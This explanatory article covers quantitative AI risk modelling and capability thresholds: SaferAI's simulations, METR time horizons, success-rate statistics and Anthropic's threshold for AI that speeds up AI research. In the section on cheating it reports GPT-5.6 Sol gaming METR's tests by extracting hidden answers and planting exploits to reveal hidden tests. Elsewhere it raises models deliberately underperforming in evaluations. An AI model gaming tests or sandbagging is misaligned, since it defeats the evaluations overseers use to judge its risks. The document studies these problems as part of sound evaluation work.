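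In each run, it takes all the factors from the same expert. An expert who expects AI to make attackers both more numerous and more successful therefore produces high-risk runs, whereas the 2022 simulation would have drawn those estimates separately. But within one expert's answers, the researchers don't model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, even though they expect more people to attack when attacks work better. Leaving out a positive correlation makes the mean too low, as the table above shows.

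### The distribution that comes out

The simulation produces a distribution for the expected damage per year in each scenario. Murray and colleagues mostly report the ratio of the mean with AI help to the mean without it. By that measure, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The distributions became wider as the assumed capability increased.

For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean was above the 75th percentile of their own distribution. This happens in a lognormal distribution when the error factor exceeds about 9, which is also the result of multiplying four independent factors that each have an error factor of 3. The language model's estimates had a narrower spread and gave a much smaller increase in risk, in places less than a tenth of the experts' figure. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Most of the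 disagreement was over quantities, which the model estimated at up to 70% lower.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the risk appeared to fall when attackers used AI. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The other was that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline, which lowered the mean. A regulator who looked only at the ratio of means could conclude that AI had made the attack less harmful, when the simulated experts had only been more confident in their estimates.

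Murray and colleagues do not compare any of these results with a limit, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does give examples of claims that such a model could support. One is that if an AI system scores above some level, "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Another gives the probability that damage in a year will exceed a specific amount.

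A rule based on the first kind of claim would be very lenient, because being 90% confident that damage exceeds a limit means that the 10th percentile of the damage estimate is above that limit. In the ransomware example, with a $15 million limit and an error factor of 9, the system would fail only once its median damage reached $83 million and its mean about $200 million.

The second kind needs a calculation that SaferAI's simulation leaves out. The simulation's randomness represents only ignorance about the factors, not luck from one year to the next. Suppose everyone knows that an attack costing $10 billion happens once a century on average. The expected damage is then known to be $100 million a year, so there is no chance that it exceeds $1 billion, but about a 1% chance that the actual damage does so this year. The researchers mention a two-level simulation that would separate ignorance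 from luck, but they left it out to keep the method simple.

They acknowledge other omissions that make the estimates too low. The method is likely to underestimate risk where damage has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. It also gives no weight to routes to success that nobody has listed. The method does not add up the risk across all kinds of attack, so a regulator with a single limit would first have to decide how to divide it among the scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests that developers run such models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

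### A Bayesian network for phishing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper based on a workshop, describes only two methods for modelling AI-enabled risks. One is SaferAI's and the other is a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds. Jackson and her colleagues proposed such networks in January 2026, using AI-assisted phishing as their case study. They break qualitative knowledge about attackers down into measurable variables and combine them into a risk estimate.

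A small invented network shows how this handles dependence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI system greatly helps phishers. If it does, 20% of victims open the malicious link and half of those give away a password. If it doesn't, the figures are 5% and 10%. The chance of stealing a password from a given victim is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.35%.

An analyst who averaged each step first would get 9.5% for the link and 22% for the password, which multiply to only 2.1%. The network avoids this error because both steps depend on the same variable. The analyst can also use it to update the estimates with new evidence. If a trial gives a result that is four times as likely if the AI system greatly helps phishers as if it doesn't, the chance that it greatly helps them rises from 30% to 63%, and the chance of stealing a password rises to 6.5%.

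The 3.35% is a mean because the calculation averages over whether the system helps, so comparing it with a limit tests the mean. To test a percentile instead, the analyst would have to put a distribution on the numbers in the network, as SaferAI does, and run the network many times.

SaferAI's estimates also depend on accurate benchmark scores. If evaluators fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, the estimates will be too low in every scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that if a network included this possibility, its probability would influence the result more than any other parameter.

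## Success rates and task lengths as capability thresholds

The benchmark scores used in a risk model are estimates too, and so is any finding that an AI system "can" do something. Such a finding also depends on how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber capability, for example, sets no minimum success rate for a model's attacks on "reasonably well-defended targets". The same test results could qualify a model as "High" if one success is enough, but not if it has to succeed half the time or nearly every time.

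Suppose an AI system completes a certain attack in 30% of its runs. It falls below a threshold that requires success half the time. It has a 97% chance of meeting a threshold that requires at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 0.2% chance of meeting one that requires five successes in a row. The right requirement depends on the attacker. A criminal who can try thousands of small firms needs only an occasional success, while a spy whose first failure would alert the target needs a tool that works the first time.

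A published reliability figure may not determine the success rate per attempt. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. The share of all attempts that were correct could be as low as 62.5%, if the model got all the remaining questions wrong every time, or as high as 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the model meets a threshold of 75% per attempt.

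### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research group, includes a success rate in its measure of AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

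1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks.
3. It runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for earlier measurements.)
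4. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI systems, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time does strongly predict whether a model succeeds. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

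chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>).

*How to game the METR plot* explains that the fit estimates both h and the curve's steepness (β here) from recorded successes and failures. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance requires (t/h)<sup>β</sup> to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4<sup>1/β</sup>. The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

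On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, sets out to explain that figure. METR put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Required success rate | Longest task that meets it |
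|---|---|
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

The last row extrapolates the curve further than METR's tasks can support, so it isn't a reliable measurement. But it shows how much the choice of success rate can affect which models a rule covers. A rule about 40-hour tasks would cover Opus 4.5 if it required a 20% success rate, but the model would fall far short if the rule required 80%.

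The choice of success rate also affects how much models seem to improve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, therefore had more than twice GPT-5's horizon at 50% but almost the same horizon at 80%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, so this test can't be used to check a threshold that requires near-perfect reliability.

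A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had an even chance on every task, five attempts at each would produce at least one success on 97% of them. If it has an even chance on only the mixed third, that figure falls to about 66%. Retrying helps less in the second case because all the attempts at a task depend on the same unknown, which is how likely the model is to succeed at that particular task. The 50 deployments of the doubtful system shared an unknown in the same way.

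Task length can also mislead as a scale, because equal multiples of time aren't always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company whose model has a 3-minute horizon has less margin below a 30-minute threshold than the tenfold gap suggests. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall within the flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

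### The success rate and the confidence interval

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon to show how precisely it has estimated the horizon. This 95% is easy to confuse with the 50% or 80% in the horizon's name, which refers to the model's success rate. METR calculates the interval by drawing many random samples from its own data, fitting the curve to each and measuring how much the horizon varies. More tasks and runs would narrow the interval without making the model more reliable.

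As in the example of the coin from the drawer, the success rate reflects luck and the differences between tasks, while the interval reflects uncertainty about where the curve lies. METR blurs the two when it describes the 50% horizon as the task length for which it would predict success "with 50% confidence".

A threshold has to specify both the success rate that defines the time horizon and the required probability that a model's horizon is over the limit. "The 80% horizon is more likely than not to be over 40 hours" is a much stronger claim about a model than "there is an 80% chance that the 50% horizon is over 40 hours", but a careless drafter could write "40 hours at 80%" for either.

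### A 40-hour threshold

Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model's 50% horizon reaches 40 hours, about a working week. METR's figures for three models from 2026 are as follows.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
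| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

If the rule applies to the central estimate, neither Claude model has reached the threshold. If it applies to the upper end of the interval, both have, and Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026. If it applies to the lower end, none of the models has.

If Mythos Preview's horizon follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 16 hours and a 97.5th percentile of 55 hours, the mean is about 20 hours, the 95th percentile is about 45 hours, and there is a 7% chance that the horizon is over 40 hours. That chance is probably too low, because METR said "at least" 16 hours. This calculation uses a confidence interval as a distribution of belief, which it strictly isn't, but often nothing else is available.

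METR chose those words because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't to estimate the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show where that limit was. Lee quotes Rein's warning about the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A 40-hour threshold that relies on this measurement is therefore beyond its reliable range, and a model could cross it without METR being able to tell.

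The earlier argument for using the mean doesn't apply to horizons, because a task length isn't a probability. With the cheating runs discarded, a lognormal distribution for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon with a median of 71 hours and a 97.5th percentile of 11,400 hours has a mean of about 2,000 hours, a full working year. That mean comes almost entirely from horizons too long for anyone to measure. Minimising expected harm instead requires a risk model to estimate the harm at each possible horizon, so that those harms can be averaged, weighted by probability.

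### When the model cheats

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, come from the same runs. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same basic setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the effect to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots.

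Each way of scoring has a drawback. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which keeps the meaning of the task but treats a model that took a shortcut as though it couldn't have done the work. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length. The estimate is below the 40-hour rule's threshold with the usual scoring and above it with the other two methods. If a company's rule didn't specify the scoring method, the company could decide after the test whether the model had crossed the threshold.

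METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, while treating it as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on scores from the company whose model it was evaluating, and METR notes that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR also says OpenAI's review didn't change any of its conclusions.

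Later measurements haven't removed the difficulty. After adding Mythos Preview in early May 2026, METR added no other model to its public list through the start of September. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they state in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

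### Whose hours

Anyone setting a 40-hour threshold also needs to specify whose working time it refers to. METR's contractors are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more strongly that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. If the true human times were half as long, every horizon would halve, and METR's intervals would not reflect the error, because resampling the same data can't reveal a bias that affects all of it.

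Companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. These estimates put the 50% horizon for AI research at OpenAI in October at no more than a few hours, though METR had measured 12 hours for a model released in February.

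In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. He estimates about 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours. His OpenAI figure is already higher than the company's own, because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Naam concludes that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do. He is probably right about research inside an AI company, and METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than real work.

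The shorter horizon isn't necessarily right for every threshold. An attack on a computer network has a clear goal and quick feedback, so it may resemble METR's tasks more than it resembles a research project. Outsiders can also run METR's test on any public model, whereas only the company can see how often its own agents succeed. A rule about AI that speeds up research should probably use the company's records, if others can check them.

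### Three successes in ten

A single hard test raises a simpler statistical problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems on a network range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. Each run takes a long time, so the institute does few of them. In one set of ten runs, a system completed the attack three times.

If a system succeeds in three of ten runs, its observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about one time in 40, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as unlikely. This result is therefore too uncertain to settle whether a rule applies that covers systems succeeding at least half the time. A system with a true rate of 50% would get three or fewer successes in ten runs 17% of the time. With 30 successes in 100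 runs, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%, which excludes 50%.

Even if a system fails all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be about 14%, because a system with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). This is a one-sided 95% bound. The two-sided convention used for the three successes would give 17%, so a rule also has to specify which one it uses. With the one-sided bound, evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

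As with risks, whether a system passes can depend on which statistic is compared with the limit. Suppose an evaluator thinks before the test that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 20 failures in 20 runs, her distribution has a median of 3.2%, a mean of 4.5% and a 95th percentile of 13%. If the limit is a 4% success rate, the system passes by the median but fails by the mean and the 95th percentile. An evaluator who was more sceptical of the system's ability before the test would get lower figures from the same 20 runs.

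The runs also don't show what would happen on a different network. A hundred runs on one range would measure the success rate on that range accurately, but GPT-5's results showed that a model may always solve one task and never solve another of the same length. If a threshold concerns "reasonably well-defended targets" in general, ten runs on each of ten different ranges would be better evidence than a hundred runs on one.

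### More attempts, better tools, longer budgets

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. It includes writing prompts, choosing tools, and building the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model take actions and receive the results. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. These precautions are sensible, but they cover only the improvements that METR thought of and had time to try.

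An evaluation can miss an ability that attackers could use, because attackers may be able to make more attempts than evaluators. A system that succeeds in 2% of runs has a 67% chance of failing all of 20 test runs. An attacker who makes 100 independent runs against similar targets has an 87% chance of at least one success.

Better tools have their largest effect on long tasks, because small gains at each step multiply. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ends the run. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack in 21% of runs. If better tools, such as a scaffold that lets the system notice and undo its mistakes, raise that per-step rate to 99%, it succeeds in 74% of runs. The system would then cross a 50% threshold without any change to the model itself.

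A limit on time or tokens can hide an ability completely. If the budget runs out after 20 steps of a 30-step task, the measured success rate is zero however good the system is. Doubling the budget later could raise the rate to 74%, and evaluators could not have anticipated this from the earlier runs unless they had recorded how far the system got.

METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which is a reason to doubt that models always behave in tests as they would elsewhere.

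METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out, since resampling the runs shows only how results vary under the conditions of those runs. An evaluator can include it by multiplying the horizon by a further uncertain factor, as in a chain of uncertain steps. Nobody knows the right factor, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is exactly 1. In the distribution for Mythos Preview, the median horizon is 16 hours, and the chance that the horizon is over 40 hours is 7%. If later tools would multiply the horizon by a factor with a median of 1.5 and an error factor of 2, the median rises to 24 hours and the chance of exceeding 40 hours rises to about 25%.

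A system that completes a task without cheating has the ability to do it, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools, a larger budget or more attempts. This matters most when a rule requires safeguards unless the company can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators should then test with at least the resources that a likely attacker would have, and repeat the test when better tools appear, even if the company hasn't changed the model.

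## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Most company thresholds don't include a number. Anthropic worries that AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then help even more, so that dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. It has found it hard to tell whether the pace has doubled.

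### Four wordings in sixteen months

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules dating from September 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms.

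Version 3.0, in February 2026, described the danger as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, which took effect in April, specified that Anthropic meant capabilities, and the company called the change a clarification. Under the other reading, Anthropic might already have reached the threshold, because half of the staff it surveyed in November 2025 said that AI had at least doubled their productivity.

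Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report released with the model, summarises the threshold in version 3.1. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if automating AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the doubling in more detail. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate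 further if the trend continues.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

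This wording specifies the event, the baseline and the limit, but not the statistic.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap if it crosses the threshold. In the July version, these goals include ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development work, and outside review of its published risk reports. Anthropic is not obliged to stop. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security against the most capable states, but does not promise to adopt them on its own.

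### What staff said about their productivity

Anthropic at first used automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the research thresholds. It set a score for each test, and a model that fell short was clearly below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores in November 2025, scoring 0.604 on one test with a limit of 0.6, so the company also asked its staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes a survey of 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of the company's coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a similar survey, and Anthropic also ran one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported percentage gains for the two Opus models and a multiple for Mythos Preview.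 The table converts them all to multiples, so a gain of 100% becomes 2×.

| Model | Respondents | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2× | 3.2× | not given |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2× | 2.5× | not given |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | number not given | not given | not given | about 4× |

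For Opus 4.5, Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out by the survey if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity boost was below 3×. The median was 2×, comfortably below the limit, but the mean was 3.2×, which would have been above it. (If Anthropic meant a gain of 300% by "3×", both would have been below the limit.) The mean was higher because of the nine participants who reported the largest boosts. The other nine reported 2× or less, so the top nine must have averaged at least 4.4×. A result above the limit would have meant that the survey couldn't rule out the threshold, not that the model had crossed it.

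Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on why the answers differ. Suppose a company's researchers are equally productive, then a quarter of them become ten times as productive and the rest twice as productive. Their total output quadruples, which matches the mean gain of 4×, while the median gain is 2×. If instead everyone gains about the same amount and some people are bad at estimating it, the median is a better guide because a few wild guesses barely affect it. A survey of this kind can't distinguish the two cases.

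The mean gain was lower for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was more capable. Anthropic contrasts the more modest figures with earlier surveys, which focused on its heaviest users. The answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. Removing a single 700% answer would lower the mean gain from 152% to 115%, or from 2.5× to about 2.2×.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported only that the distribution was wide and that the geometric mean was on the order of 4× compared with having no AI help. If the answers were lognormal, the ordinary mean would be about 5× with the spread of the Opus 4.6 answers, or 6.4× with the spread of the Opus 4.5 answers. The median would be about 4× in both cases, so the typical answer may have doubled in two months. But Anthropic changed the statistic and may also have changed the question and the mix of respondents, so the three results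 don't form a reliable trend.

### When "unlikely" covers everything below 50%

Anthropic also asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on this survey to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

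METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey couldn't support that conclusion. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

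In follow-up conversations, Anthropic checked whether people who gave alarming answers had misunderstood the question, but it did not check this for people who gave reassuring answers. Even without any pressure on respondents, this can only lower the number of alarming answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A more accurate summary is therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

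The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its opening told them that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this and the small sample as minor problems. It was more concerned that people may be poor judges of how AI affects their work. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20% on average.

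METR also objected that AI could accelerate research dramatically without replacing researchers. For example, AI systems could do all the programming, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher might not detect this acceleration.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but asked for no redactions.) METR's reasons included its own evaluations of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't vindicate the survey. Outside reviewers also won't have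 months of public use to rely on when they judge a model before its release, or a model like Mythos Preview that Anthropic gives only to selected partners.

In a survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one said it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would reduce these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold those conversations this time.

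### A bend in the trend

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tried to measure the pace of progress directly. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-takers' ability on one scale, so models can be compared even if they have taken different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

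Anthropic then plotted the scores of its best models over time, chose a date as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores have risen twice as fast since the breakpoint as before it.

A made-up example shows how much the breakpoint matters. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each scores 6 points higher than the last, from 100 at the start to 124 after 24 months. Three months later, it releases a model that scores 133. The early slope is 1 point a month. Measured from three different breakpoints to the new model, the later slope gives these ratios:

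- from month 24, 9 points in 3 months, a ratio of 3
- from month 18, 15 points in 9 months, a ratio of 1.7
- from month 12, 21 points in 15 months, a ratio of 1.4

The scores are the same in each case, but the later breakpoint spreads the jump over less time. It also makes the ratio more sensitive to error. If the new model's true score could be 3 points higher or lower, the ratio could be from 2 to 4 with a breakpoint at month 24, but only from 1.2 to 1.6 with a breakpoint at month 12.

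Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether the rate of progress had doubled depended on the breakpoint. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the model's score, which was large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. The July wording would probably give lower ratios, since it compares new progress with the fastest earlier stretch as well as the expected rate.

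Anthropic uses the slope to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. This inference could be wrong, because slower growth in compute could hide a gain from automated research. In this case the slope showed an acceleration, so Anthropic had to argue that AI hadn't caused it.

### Why Anthropic found the threshold uncrossed

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. The most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people responsible for the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Their account would explain the bend in the trend, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic says the research is too sensitive to publish the details, though it gave external reviewers more information.

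Anthropic also argued that the slope is weak evidence of Mythos Preview's own effect on research, because any help from AI in building the model came from earlier models, and its own contribution will only show up in its successors. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, counters that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. The reply is correct, but it only matters if the earlier models contributed more than the interviews indicated.

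Another reason was that Anthropic had looked into several early staff claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. In each case, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had focused on the positive claims. As with the follow-ups to the Opus 4.6 survey, this check was much more likely to lower the estimate of what AI had done than to raise it.

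The remaining argument was that a gain in productivity produces a smaller gain in progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale, and adding researchers doesn't provide more of it. Anthropic calculated that the uplift its staff reported had less than doubled the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift.

Anthropic's main reason was instead a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, based on how staff were using the model. The model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. In one example, after Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a better result by chance. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model with such weaknesses could double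 the pace of progress through narrower skills. METR thought Anthropic had neglected this possibility for Opus 4.6.

Results from outside testers were mixed. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer might have needed several days to a week to do the same. But the problem was unusually well defined and easy to check. The model also still tested its ideas too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

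Anthropic says it is less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than it was for any earlier model. Two months before, it had called its case for Opus 4.6 "more tenuous than for any previous model". It gave no probability with either statement, so readers can't tell whether the chance that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold was nearer 5% or 40%. A rule might reasonably treat those two figures very differently.

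### From productivity to progress

Anthropic hasn't published the calculation that turns a 4× uplift into less than a doubling of progress. Redwood Research offers a simple one, in which "4×" means that AI help is worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast without AI, from writing code to attending meetings. This interpretation is demanding, because someone who would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI may have gained much less than that. Some of the work may not have been worth the time without AI.

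On that interpretation, Redwood Research estimates the speed of AI research as

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>,

where labour and compute are multiples of their usual levels. If both rise fourfold, research goes four times as fast. If only labour does, it goes 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, times as fast, because people have more ideas than the available compute can test.

Research is only part of AI progress. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which it assumes AI help doesn't affect. This gives

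pace of AI progress = 2/3 × uplift<sup>0.55</sup> + 1/3.

An uplift of 4× makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. Making progress twice as fast requires an uplift of about 5.3×, because the first term has to reach 5/3, which means uplift<sup>0.55</sup> has to be 2.5.

Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The two-thirds share of progress from algorithms is also a rough estimate. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three, so algorithms account for half of progress. The table shows the results for each share.

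| Exponent | Progress at 4×, algorithms two-thirds | Uplift needed to double it | Progress at 4×, algorithms half | Uplift needed to double it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× | 1.3× | 39× |
| 0.55 | 1.75× | 5.3× | 1.6× | 7.4× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× | 1.8× | 4.8× |

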